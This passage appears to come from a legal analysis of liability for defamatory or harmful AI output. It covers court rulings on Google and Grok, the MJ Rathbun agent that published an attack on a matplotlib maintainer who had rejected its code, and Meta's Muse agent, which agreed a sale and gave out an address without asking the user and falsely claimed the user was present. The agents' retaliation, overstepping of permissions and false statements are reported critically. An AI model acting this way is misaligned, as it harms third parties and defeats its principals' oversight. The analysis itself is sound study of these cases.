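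This judgment is also provisional, and it came from a court of first instance. Google had a month to appeal to the higher regional court. *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"* (Becker and Hill, 2026) reports that Google had indicated it would appeal, while TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* says it is not known whether it did.

The two courts attributed the text on different grounds. For the Hamburg court, it was enough that xAI ran the account. For the Munich court, it mattered that Google's system had composed the text and that Google controlled the system. Either ground makes xAI responsible for @grok's statements, but the two can make different parties responsible when a hobbyist runs the account and a large company supplies the model.

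### Section 230 and the need to prove fault

An American plaintiff faces two obstacles that Campact did not. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider". A person defamed by an X user can therefore sue the user but generally not X. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

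This definition makes the immunity doubtful for AI-written text. If a user of X writes that a bicycle shop sells stolen goods, the information comes from the user. If @grok writes it in answer to a neutral question, xAI's system has composed the accusation, and it is hard to name anyone else who provided it. xAI could argue that a model only rearranges what other people have written, which is plausible for a quotation or close summary but very weak for an accusation no one had made before. The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix* (2025) treats the question as open, and reports that developers, platforms and users could all be liable, depending on how far humans were involved.

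The other obstacle is fault. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the particular people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. No employee at a company like xAI or Google reads a typical answer before it appears, so there may be nobody who had it.

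### The American suits

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, lost his case against OpenAI on these grounds. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document, and it replied that it could not open the link. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary that wrongly identified Walters as the group's treasurer and described him as accused of embezzlement. The complaint contained nothing of the kind, and Riehl found within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong.

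In May 2025 a judge in Georgia granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended Walters's claim without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl's position was unusual because, as Goldman (2025) notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he knew that such systems tend to invent things, had seen several warnings and was on the board of the group in question. Walters also failed to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool and knew that it could make things up, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known that this particular output would probably be false.

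The result in Walters v OpenAI offers little guidance on a false post that thousands of people read. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) considers the case worth revisiting partly because of what it left unresolved.

Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. He sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not claim they were true. Starbuck had complained on X about Google's earlier chatbot in 2023 and 2024, and he wrote to the company on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared.

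On July 24, 2026, Delaware Superior Court judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit (Adams 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The ruling does not decide whether Google defamed Starbuck. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Google's motion argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication to other people, actual malice or damage, and Adams rejected all three arguments for now. The motion did not rely on Section 230.

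Starbuck's evidence of malice varies widely in quality. He relies partly on statements Google's AI made about itself, including that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The AI's statements are unlikely to carry much weight later, because a language model can generate such a number without access to usage records, and Starbuck's own case is that this system produces false claims about him. His letters are better evidence because they may show that particular people at Google knew of the problem and did nothing. That depends on what the letters contained and who read them, which the next stage of the case should show.

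A defamation case involving a University of Tennessee coach was also testing the law on AI-generated content as of November 20, 2026. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) frames it as a question about human responsibility. Several other suits have produced no ruling on that question. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) reports that a suit against Microsoft went to arbitration and that Starbuck settled an earlier one against Meta. In Illinois, a man sued Google over an AI Overview that described him as serving a life sentence for multiple murders. Google's motion to dismiss was pending in November 2025 (*Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues*, Mealey's, 2025).

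### Warnings, provoked answers and useful speech

A warning that the AI makes mistakes is a reasonable defence when the only reader has seen and understood it, as Riehl had. It is much less convincing for a public reply, which reaches people who never opened the chatbot or agreed to its terms. Google told the Munich judges that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that being able to check does not excuse a false statement, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. They added that an overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link.

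The judges also found no sign in the overview that it might be unreliable. TCI Law says current overviews end with the notice "AI responses may include mistakes" in small grey type, and suggests a prominent notice at the top instead. That might help the reader more than the publisher. Someone told that a shop is probably a scam, but that the AI may be wrong, might still buy elsewhere. In *Starbuck*, Adams put off the question of warnings because there was no evidence yet of which users had seen which one.

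Companies also object that users provoke false answers. Riehl kept asking after ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document, and the Munich searches contained the word "scam". The Munich judges replied that the case was about Google's answer, not the question. Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word to anyone who typed the publisher's name.

Provocation is a stronger defence when only the person who provoked the text read it, because defamation requires that a statement reach a third person. Starbuck will have to prove that other people received the statements he sues over. An agent's reply on X is public immediately, so its operator will rarely be able to argue that only the provoker saw it. If a commenter tricks the bicycle shop's agent into calling a rival a thief, the commenter may share the blame, but the rival did nothing to provoke the statement. An elaborate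 and new trick might still help the shop on the question of fault, but a trick that had worked before would help much less.

The burden on speech is the most serious of these defences. TCI Law points out that the legally safest AI would never write anything negative about a company or a person. Such a system would be useless to someone who wants to know whether a suspicious e-mail is a fraud. Becker and Hill also doubt that a company can ever fully control what its system writes, however much it spends on monitoring.

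The Munich judges accepted that Google can in principle invoke freedom of opinion. They gave it little weight because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction, so Google's interest in it was mainly commercial. This reasoning addresses only the speaker's side of the objection. Readers also have an interest in accurate warnings about real scams, whether or not a human holds the opinion. The judges also said Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible, which is fair but leaves open how much useful information would disappear.

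A duty to correct after a complaint would address much of the concern. In Popular Science's *Radio host sues ChatGPT developer over allegedly libelous claims*, the law professor Lyrissa Lidsky raised the possibility of protecting companies that correct false accusations as soon as they learn of them. Such a rule would not have protected Google in Munich, where a similar text was still appearing eight days after the letter. It would also give people nothing for harm done before they complained, and they might never find out what a chatbot told others in private. The second problem is smaller with public replies, because the victim can usually see the post and point to it.

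### Running an agent on somebody else's model

xAI built Grok and also runs its account. Most individuals who set up an agent write the instructions and control the account, but get the model from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The Hamburg reasoning applies to them with little change, because it depends on who runs the account and presents the statements there. If a hobbyist's agent falsely accused a shop of fraud, the hobbyist would be in xAI's position.

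The Munich reasoning fits the hobbyist less well, since the hobbyist has no influence over the model's algorithms. But the hobbyist can rewrite the instructions, hold back posts that name people, delete the accusation or switch the agent off. That control is all an order to stop requires, and a German court can make one without finding fault, as the judges in Hamm did against Aesthetify on other legal grounds. To get compensation, the shop would have to show fault, and it would then matter more that the hobbyist had not built the model and could not have predicted the accusation.

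In the United States, Section 230 protects users of online services as well as their providers. An operator might therefore argue that the text came from the company behind the model and that the agent only passed it on. But the operator wrote the agent's instructions and set it to publish, and even someone only partly responsible for content counts as a content provider. An operator who told the agent to be provocative about local businesses would have a weaker argument than one who asked for neutral summaries. None of these American decisions settles the point. X would have the ordinary Section 230 defence for the hobbyist's agent, but it is doubtful whether xAI has one for Grok.

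The company that made the model could argue that it only gave a draft to a customer, who then published it. Lambert gives the example of a reporter who puts an AI's false answer about a football player into an article without checking it. The player then sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. When an agent posts without review, there is no reporter to check the answer, so the operator is the nearest person who could have arranged a check. Individuals who use AI can also be sued. ABA Journal's *If you can't shake it off, demand it be taken off* describes a defamation suit in Maryland against the man behind a YouTube gossip channel, who, according to the complaint, used an AI-generated voice to help hide his identity.

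Fault may be easier to prove against an individual than against Google, because only one person's knowledge matters. An operator who never saw the post also has a weak defence if its subject is a private person, because letting a program publish accusations about named people unread can easily be criticised as negligent. Once the subject has complained, the operator can no longer claim ignorance, and leaving the post online could help to prove actual malice if the accusation is repeated and the subject sues over the repetition.

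But if the person a post is about complains by replying to it, the reply goes into the model's prompt, and the operator may never read it. The law often treats a principal as knowing what a human representative learns, but a program is not a representative in that sense. A court might still decide that an operator who offers no other way to complain has chosen not to know about complaints.

Complaining to the maker of the model may not help, especially when the agent runs on a downloaded copy. In a letter to Google's chief executive, US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) objected that Google had responded to defamatory output from its Gemma model by removing the model from one of its own services, although people had already downloaded it in large numbers. Google cannot correct what a downloaded copy writes on someone else's computer. The agent's operator can, but a victim first has to identify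 the operator, which was difficult after the MJ Rathbun agent published its post.

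## The MJ Rathbun agent and its anonymous operator

MJ Rathbun was an AI agent that proposed corrections to scientific software and kept a blog about its work. In February 2026 it published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected one of its contributions. Its operator later said, anonymously, that they had not ordered the article or read it before it appeared. Shambaugh had only a username, whereas Campact and the Munich publisher knew which company to sue.

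### A rejected contribution

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. It is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to it by opening a *pull request* on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a maintainer then accepts or closes the request. Shambaugh wrote four posts about the incident. In the first, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he explained that poor AI-written contributions had been wearing the maintainers out, so they now required a human who understood the changes to be involved in any new code.

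The agent, whose GitHub username was crabby-rathbun, opened a pull request to speed up a few operations. In a blog post dated February 10, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it described replacing one function in 52 places across 20 files, failing the project's automatic tests, and then cutting the change to nine places in four files. Matplotlib had set the task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. He closed the pull request, remarking that the task was for human contributors. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

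The agent then looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, wrote an article of about 1,100 words, published it on its blog and linked to it under the closed pull request. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log on the same blog, records these steps and includes "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. The article presented Shambaugh as a hypocrite who made the same kind of improvement himself and shut out a competitor because of ego and insecurity. The comment linking to the article, quoted by Willison (2026) in his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, ended with "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

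The agent then posted an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, dated February 11, the same day as the article. It called its response "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing, according to the text that survives in Longterm Wiki's copy. The article stayed online, and the agent kept proposing code to other projects.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its article rather than his account. The technology site Ars Technica then ran a story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that a reporter's AI tool had made up. Ars retracted the story and the reporter apologised. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called this an example of accountability working, since readers knew which publication to blame and could press it to do better. At that point, nobody had come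 forward to answer for the agent.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the project had personally harmed him. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then stopped posting.

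### The set-up and the personality file

The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that had become popular only weeks earlier and lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts by itself. The operator ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from their own files, and gave it separate accounts. They switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. They told the agent to create and manage its own scheduled tasks for checking mentions, finding projects, proposing code and answering comments. They also had it build a website and blog often, so that they could read about its work there instead of receiving messages, and the agent later used this blog to publish its attack on Shambaugh.

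Most of these precautions protected the operator. The virtual machine kept the agent away from the operator's data, and the separate accounts avoided linking its behaviour to their name. The maintainers had no comparable protection, such as a rule requiring approval for any draft about a named person. The operator thought that, at worst, maintainers could close a pull request and block the account.

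OpenClaw gives each agent a plain-text file called SOUL.md, which describes the character the model should play and which the agent itself can edit. The operator published this agent's version, and Shambaugh reproduced it on The Shamblog. Several lines bear on what happened:

- *"Your a scientific programming God!"* The spelling suggests that a person wrote this one. It encourages the model to treat a refusal as a mistake by somebody less competent.
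- *"Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you."* This stands under the heading "Don't stand down". A model can easily class an ordinary rejection as bullying.
- *"Call things out."* The line continues with a preference for charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating.
- *"Champion Free Speech."* On a blog with no editor, this favours publishing.
- *"Don't be an asshole."* The file presents this as part of the only real rule, along with keeping private information private. After that, "Everything else is fair game."

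None of this is an instruction to attack anyone, and the last rule arguably forbids it. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, since getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration". Some of the agent's character came from OpenClaw's default file, which already encourages an agent to have opinions and to update the file as it learns who it is.

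The operator's messages seem more important than the personality file. The operator said they rarely wrote more than five to ten words at a time, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent was therefore already bringing such comments to a human, who told it to stop.

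This also weakens a point in *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper that uses the incident to illustrate how AI can leave nobody accountable. It describes the sequence from pull request to article as too fast for any human overseer to intervene. According to the agent's log, the sequence took about two hours, which is fast for someone who checks a blog now and then. But a program that needs approval before it publishes waits until a person approves, however long that takes.

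### Who wrote the article

Shambaugh considered three explanations for the article and gave each one odds.

He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval. GitHub records show the agent active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours in. The research and several posts of about 1,000 words came too quickly for a person working by hand, and they contained obviously invented facts. The style also differed from that of the operator's statement, which had spelling mistakes, a more wandering argument and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a human troll were behind it.

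Within that 75%, Shambaugh was unsure where the combative lines in SOUL.md came from. The operator may have written them, as the mistakes in some lines suggest, or the agent may have added them through repeated edits, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Other lines read like AI writing, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. Shambaugh thought the answer was somewhere between the two.

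Shambaugh thought there was a 20% chance that the operator ordered the article or saw it coming and approved it. The operator was anonymous, had an obvious reason to play down their part, waited six days and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Possible motives were attention and money. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspected opportunists unconnected to the agent.

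The remaining 5% covered the possibility that a human was posing as an AI or prompting a chatbot by hand. Nobody had documented an attack like this before. Shambaugh cited an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

These odds are the judgement of one well-informed person, who was also the target. The activity records are good evidence against a human doing everything by hand, but very little evidence of whether the operator sent one message. An agent working around the clock would leave much the same trace on GitHub whether it decided to write the article itself or was told to. The choice between 75% and 20% therefore depends mostly on the operator's word, the apparent lack of motive and the fit between SOUL.md and the article. Willison thought the behaviour looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone,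 but added that it is trivial to prompt one to do it.

Only the operator could settle the matter, because outsiders have no record of the prompts, the private messages, the earlier versions of SOUL.md or which model wrote the article. The agent's blog carried a copy of SOUL.md that matched the operator's apart from several missing lines at the end, but the operator could post to that blog too, so the match proves little. The agent's remarks about itself are also weak evidence. In one comment it claimed that its operator had told it only after the incident not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, and also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought it was confused. Its remarks are about as unreliable as the statements by Google's AI about its own bias in Robert Starbuck's lawsuit.

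As Shambaugh reproduced it, the operator's denial includes an apparent admission: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The line comes between a denial of having ordered the attack and a denial of having reviewed the post, so the operator probably left out a "not", though a lawyer for Shambaugh would still ask about it.

Shambaugh argued that the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to everyone else, because easy, untraceable attacks are now possible either way. That is a fair warning, but the degree of autonomy makes a large difference to the operator's liability. If the operator ordered the article, the operator is effectively its author. The harder legal questions arise only if the operator is telling the truth about not having ordered it.

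### Fact, opinion and defamation

No court has ruled on the case. Suppose, then, that the operator's account is accurate and that Shambaugh sued for defamation. Some of the elements would cause no trouble, since the article named him and anyone could read it. Whether it contained a false statement of fact is less certain. The agent's posts mixed several kinds of claim:

| Claim | Fact or opinion | Likely treatment |
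|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the pull request because an AI had opened it, without a technical review | Fact | Largely true |
| Matplotlib accepted his 25% speedup but not the agent's 36% speedup | Fact | Open to checking; misleading if it leaves out that the task was for beginners |
| He is prejudiced, a gatekeeper and a hypocrite | Opinion | Generally protected where readers can see the facts behind it |
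| He acted out of ego, insecurity and fear of AI | Mostly opinion | Speculation about motive, unless it suggests hidden facts |
| Invented details about him | Fact | The best basis for a claim, if a particular detail is false and harmful |

In his first post, preserved on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh objected that the article "presented hallucinated details as truth". To win a defamation claim, he would have to identify those details and show that they damaged him. An invented benchmark result, for example, might not harm his reputation. The accusations about his character and motives probably hurt most, but American courts are most reluctant to treat those as statements of fact. Shambaugh and The Decoder both call the article defamatory, which is natural in ordinary speech, but an American judge might well disagree. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, *Incident 1373*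 more cautiously records "claims Shambaugh disputed".

If some detail qualified, Shambaugh would have to show that the operator was at fault. A volunteer who maintains software is probably a private person for this purpose, so negligence would generally be enough. The operator might reply that Shambaugh became a public figure through his posts and interviews, but American courts don't let defendants create that status by attacking somebody. If a court required actual malice, the operator's ignorance of the text would be a strong defence.

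Canadian law would be less favourable to the operator. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026), an article for the law firm Bennett Jones that discusses the incident, lists three things a claimant has to prove: that the words would lower the claimant's reputation in a reasonable person's eyes, that they refer to the claimant, and that they reached somebody else. The claimant does not have to show that the defendant was careless or meant harm. The difference between fact and opinion would still matter, because truth and fair comment are defences, but the operator would have to raise them.

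The dispute in Canada would then depend on whether the operator *published* the article. According to Reingold and colleagues, people who aid, assist and advise in publishing defamatory words can be liable too. They suggest that a court could find that someone did this by giving an agent objectives that make disparaging posts more likely, or by failing to install safeguards. The operator created the agent and told it to run a blog, document its dealings on GitHub there, and answer comments without asking, which goes well beyond passively providing a computer. The lawyers also rely on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but that case gives their argument less support because it concerned a company's own website and a customer who relied on the answer.

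"The AI did it" would be a poor defence in any jurisdiction, and a California statute, AB 316, now bars it. The operator might still win on the long-established ground that much of the article was opinion.

### Could the operator have seen it coming?

Shambaugh could use the operator's negligence to establish the fault that an American defamation claim requires, and could also try to sue for negligence separately. The separate claim would be difficult because courts are wary of letting people use negligence to recover for injured reputation and so avoid the limits of defamation law. In either case, the judge would look at what the operator did before the agent wrote the article.

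*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm caused by AI agents, works through a similar case in stages. The operator authorises a broad goal, then the agent turns criticism into a personal attack and publishes it without review. Under this approach, the AI's intentions don't matter, and a court would ask how much freedom the operator had deliberately given the agent and whether the operator had disregarded earlier signs of trouble.

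The operator knowingly gave the agent nearly all the autonomy it could have, but warning signs before February 11 are harder to find. Nobody had documented an agent attacking a maintainer in this way, the personality file was mild compared with what is common online, and the agent's previous post had been about array dimensions. An operator could honestly have expected only clumsy code and some irritated replies.

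But a court would normally ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the operator need not have foreseen an essay about gatekeeping. The agent's job was to send unrequested code to strangers, many of whom would refuse it. Its instructions were to push back, hold strong opinions and blog about its dealings with people. There seems to have been a considerable chance that it would eventually write something unfair about a named person who had refused its code. This would also have been easy to avoid. The operator could have barred posts about individuals, or held them for approval, and still let the agent fix bugs overnight.

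On balance, the failure looks negligent, though not overwhelmingly so for someone acting in the first weeks of OpenClaw's popularity. The same failure would be much harder to excuse now that the incident is well known.

The operator bears some responsibility for the combative lines whoever wrote them, because they either chose the character themselves or let a program rewrite its own instructions while it was posting in public. SOUL.md also contains a request to tell the user about any change. If the agent wrote the lines, either it didn't report the change and nobody was checking, or it did and the operator took no notice.

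### What vague instructions do to the person who gives them

Someone who tells an agent to "respond how you want" gets the work done and can still say they never asked for the result. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test whether people exploit this kind of distance from the result.

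In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the results themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a program, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it. One group wrote explicit rules for what to report after each roll, another chose the examples the program would learn from, and a third only set a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

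About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for a machine and between 12% and 16% of those who set it a goal. Choosing training examples also led to more cheating than writing rules. The effect appeared whether participants had to delegate or chose to. It seems that many people who won't tell a lie, or write an instruction to lie, will set a machine's goal towards profit and leave the method to it.

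The researchers also had people give written instructions to language models and to human helpers. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions that named the specific misconduct reduced the models' compliance, usually without eliminating it, and worked better than general appeals to behave well. "Don't be an asshole" is a general appeal, whereas a ban on publishing anything about a named person would have been a specific prohibition.

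The study gives courts a reason not to treat vague instructions as a sign of innocence, but it can't show what this operator wanted. The participants knew exactly what cheating meant and collected the money when it worked, whereas the operator had no clear interest in an attack on Shambaugh and may never have imagined one. Reporting a four as a six is also a simple lie, which is a different sort of wrong from publishing an article made of true statements, insults and invented details. Nobody in the experiments set a goal and got an act of retaliation they hadn't thought of.

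### Six more days

The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the operator did not explain why. The operator said that the agent had messaged them about the negative reaction to its comment, and that they replied only "you should act more professional". So they knew well before the shutdown that something had gone wrong, and a link would have shown them what it was.

This can't make the operator careless in hindsight about the original publication, but it is relevant to what came later. An old rule makes people liable for defamatory matter that they knowingly and unreasonably leave on property they control, such as graffiti on a wall. It is uncertain how far that rule applies to a web page posted by one's own software, but the operator would be in a difficult position, since they had access to the blog and could have deleted the article quickly. In Germany, the reasoning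 of the courts in Hamburg and Hamm suggests that a judge could order removal without considering fault, provided the article contained something unlawful.

The delay might also affect how a court interprets the rest of the evidence. Shambaugh guesses that the operator saw the story spread and was too interested in the experiment to stop it. If private messages confirmed this, the claim of mere inattention would be much less believable. However, the agent had apologised and did not attack anyone else during those days, so leaving it running may have added little harm beyond the article itself.

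The extent of the harm is also uncertain. Shambaugh answered within a day, and wrote on The Shamblog that his effort to counter the attack with the truth had worked "for now". He already understood OpenClaw, had removed his personal information from data brokers and had hours to spend writing. Someone without those advantages might have a stronger claim for damages but be less able to bring it.

### The people who made the tools

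*The bot that bit back* (2026), an analysis of the incident published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a particular harmful statement from responsibility for a system that can produce such statements. HIIG's contributors think responsibility for the system may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would say. They worry about what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which the machine cannot answer for its acts and the link to any human seems too weak to hold that person responsible.

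The gap looks narrower here than the phrase suggests, because one person chose the software, the goal, the blog and the lack of review. Responsibility for the system fits that person quite well, and it is close to what a court would examine in a negligence claim anyway. The idea of responsibility for the system is more useful for asking whether anyone else should answer for what the agent said.

*Acting with AI* raises the possibility that a developer or deployer is primarily liable if a system can publish damaging text without detailed permissions or a review step. OpenClaw's defaults do encourage agents to form and revise a personality. *No One to Blame* adds that the agent's human-seeming identity came from those defaults and not from a deliberate disguise, though the agent was easy to recognise because it identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, and Shambaugh spotted it at once. Anyone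 bringing a claim against the software's makers would still have to address the fact that the operator installed the software, gave the agent the accounts and told it not to ask.

The model providers were less directly involved in what the agent published. HIIG points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It counts OpenClaw agents among such models, which is doubtful, since OpenClaw is software that uses models made by others. It also concedes that several parties may share responsibility for a customised agent. The model that wrote the article may have received little more than a personality file, a closed pull request and a list of a programmer's past work. Because the operator kept switching providers, only the operator could see everything the agent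 was doing.

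## Meta's Muse, which answered buyers as if it were the seller

Meta's Muse takes much less effort to use than MJ Rathbun, an agent whose operator assembled it from open-source software and gave it its own name and accounts. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people with no technical experience, and it can write from their existing accounts. Later that month, it agreed to sell a keyboard on behalf of Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, and sent the buyer to Robb's building while Robb was out. As far as the buyer could tell, he was dealing with Robb.

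Rathbun's agent had relied on several providers, but Meta provided almost everything for Muse. It made the agent and its model, ran the agent in its own cloud, and owned Facebook Marketplace, where the messages appeared. Robb was the principal and the account holder. He and Meta shared the operator's role, because he gave the instructions and Meta kept the agent running. Meta brought Muse to the UK in November, according to *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026).

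### The keyboard sale

Robb, who regularly reviews consumer technology, told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he was trying Muse out "like a guinea pig". He wanted to see whether it could save him some haggling. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so that Muse could reply without asking him each time.

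Muse accepted a low offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer the address when he asked for it. The buyer drove half an hour, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*. The rest of this account comes from a message that Muse later sent Robb, who published a screenshot of it. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the message. The buyer arrived at about 9:15pm and wrote several times. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account. Nobody came down, and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologised to the buyer, again from Robb's account, and offered to try again another day.

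Robb says he learned of all this late that night. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. He and the buyer later made amends.

An agent's summary of its own actions is weak evidence, as the MJ Rathbun agent's confused remarks about itself showed, but this one has some support. EconoTimes reports that The Guardian reviewed the messages and put the buyer's wait at about 20 minutes, which fits the times in the screenshot. Meta's public objections concerned permission, not the order of events.

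The sale went wrong in three ways that are easy to run together, although fixing one would not have fixed the others.

| Fault | In the keyboard sale | Why it is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the permission | Muse settled a price and a visit that Robb expected to approve | An honest agent that says it is a machine can still sell too cheaply |
| Stating a falsehood | Muse wrote that Robb was there when he was out | An agent with full permission can still get this wrong |
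| Hiding the machine | The replies came from Robb's account as if he had typed them | Accurate and authorised replies would still have misled the buyer about who was writing |

### How Muse was supposed to ask first

When Meta (2026) announced Muse, it promised that the agent would check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel enforces this. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Muse cannot override it, as Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains. Together with Meta's statement, the descriptions in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) and by SiliconANGLE suggest that a message to a buyer goes through roughly these steps:

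1. Muse drafts the message and tries to send it.
2. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that already authorises the action.
3. If there is one, the message goes out.
4. If there isn't, Sentinel blocks the message or asks the user.
5. The user can allow the action once or give a standing permission, which Sentinel will find at step 2 the next time.

"Allow Always" therefore probably stopped all later permission requests about Robb's sale. Accepting an offer, giving out an address and claiming to be at home are very different acts for a seller, but a system that sorts actions by type treats them all as Marketplace replies. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes Sentinel as "an egress gate rather than a content filter", meaning it controls what leaves the machine but does not judge whether the text is true or sensible.

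Meta's examples of sensitive actions also leave a strange gap. Muse has to ask Robb before spending $50 of his money on a keyboard, but with his standing permission it could sell one for $50 less than it is worth without asking him.

Much of the safety work that Sheasha describes is meant to stop attacks. Muse cannot see the passwords it uses, separate classifiers scan for text that tries to hijack it, and Meta offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful hijacking that affects one user. These measures are sensible for a program that reads strangers' messages, but the buyer wasn't attacking Muse. He asked a seller where to collect a keyboard, and Muse had that information. Sheasha does concede that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

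Meta had a reason for not asking about every message. Its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start to approve requests reflexively. That is a real problem, but there are options between asking every time and never asking again. Li et al. (2026) give the example of an agent that wants to email a financial report to a client. An ordinary "don't ask again" option would cover all emails the agent sends while working in the sales folder, whereas a narrower permission would cover only that file and that recipient.

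According to Axios, users can also limit Muse's permissions, for instance to one service, one transaction or a period of time. Those limits would not have helped Robb, because Muse would still have let out the address and the low price even if its permission had covered only this listing on that day. He needed a limit on what a reply could do, so that Muse could answer questions about the keyboard freely but had to ask him before it agreed a price or a visit. That would have meant one or two extra questions in the whole sale, hardly enough to make anyone approve things without reading them.

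### What Robb had allowed

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first responded on X, writing that when Meta had investigated similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Sood (2026) points out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that his reply did not establish what had happened to Robb, and that Robb's screenshots did not prove Muse had overstepped a permission. Robb answered that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there.

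Robb and Meta then reviewed the activity together, and their accounts moved closer. EconoTimes reports that Robb learned his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Both accounts can be right, because Meta was describing what the settings permitted and Robb was describing what he thought he had permitted when he chose them. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. They still disagree about whether asking him once about Marketplace messages in general counts as asking him about a stranger coming to his building.

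Agency law has a more useful standard than the settings. It judges a human representative's actual authority by what the representative could reasonably believe the principal wanted when they acted. Suppose Robb had asked a friend to answer messages about the keyboard and had told the friend where buyers could collect it:

- *The address.* The friend would probably have given it to a buyer who had agreed to come, since that is what a pickup location is for.
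- *The price.* Without a minimum price from Robb, a careful friend would have checked before accepting a low offer.
- *The visit.* Any sensible friend would have made sure that Robb was at home, or at least told him that somebody was on the way.

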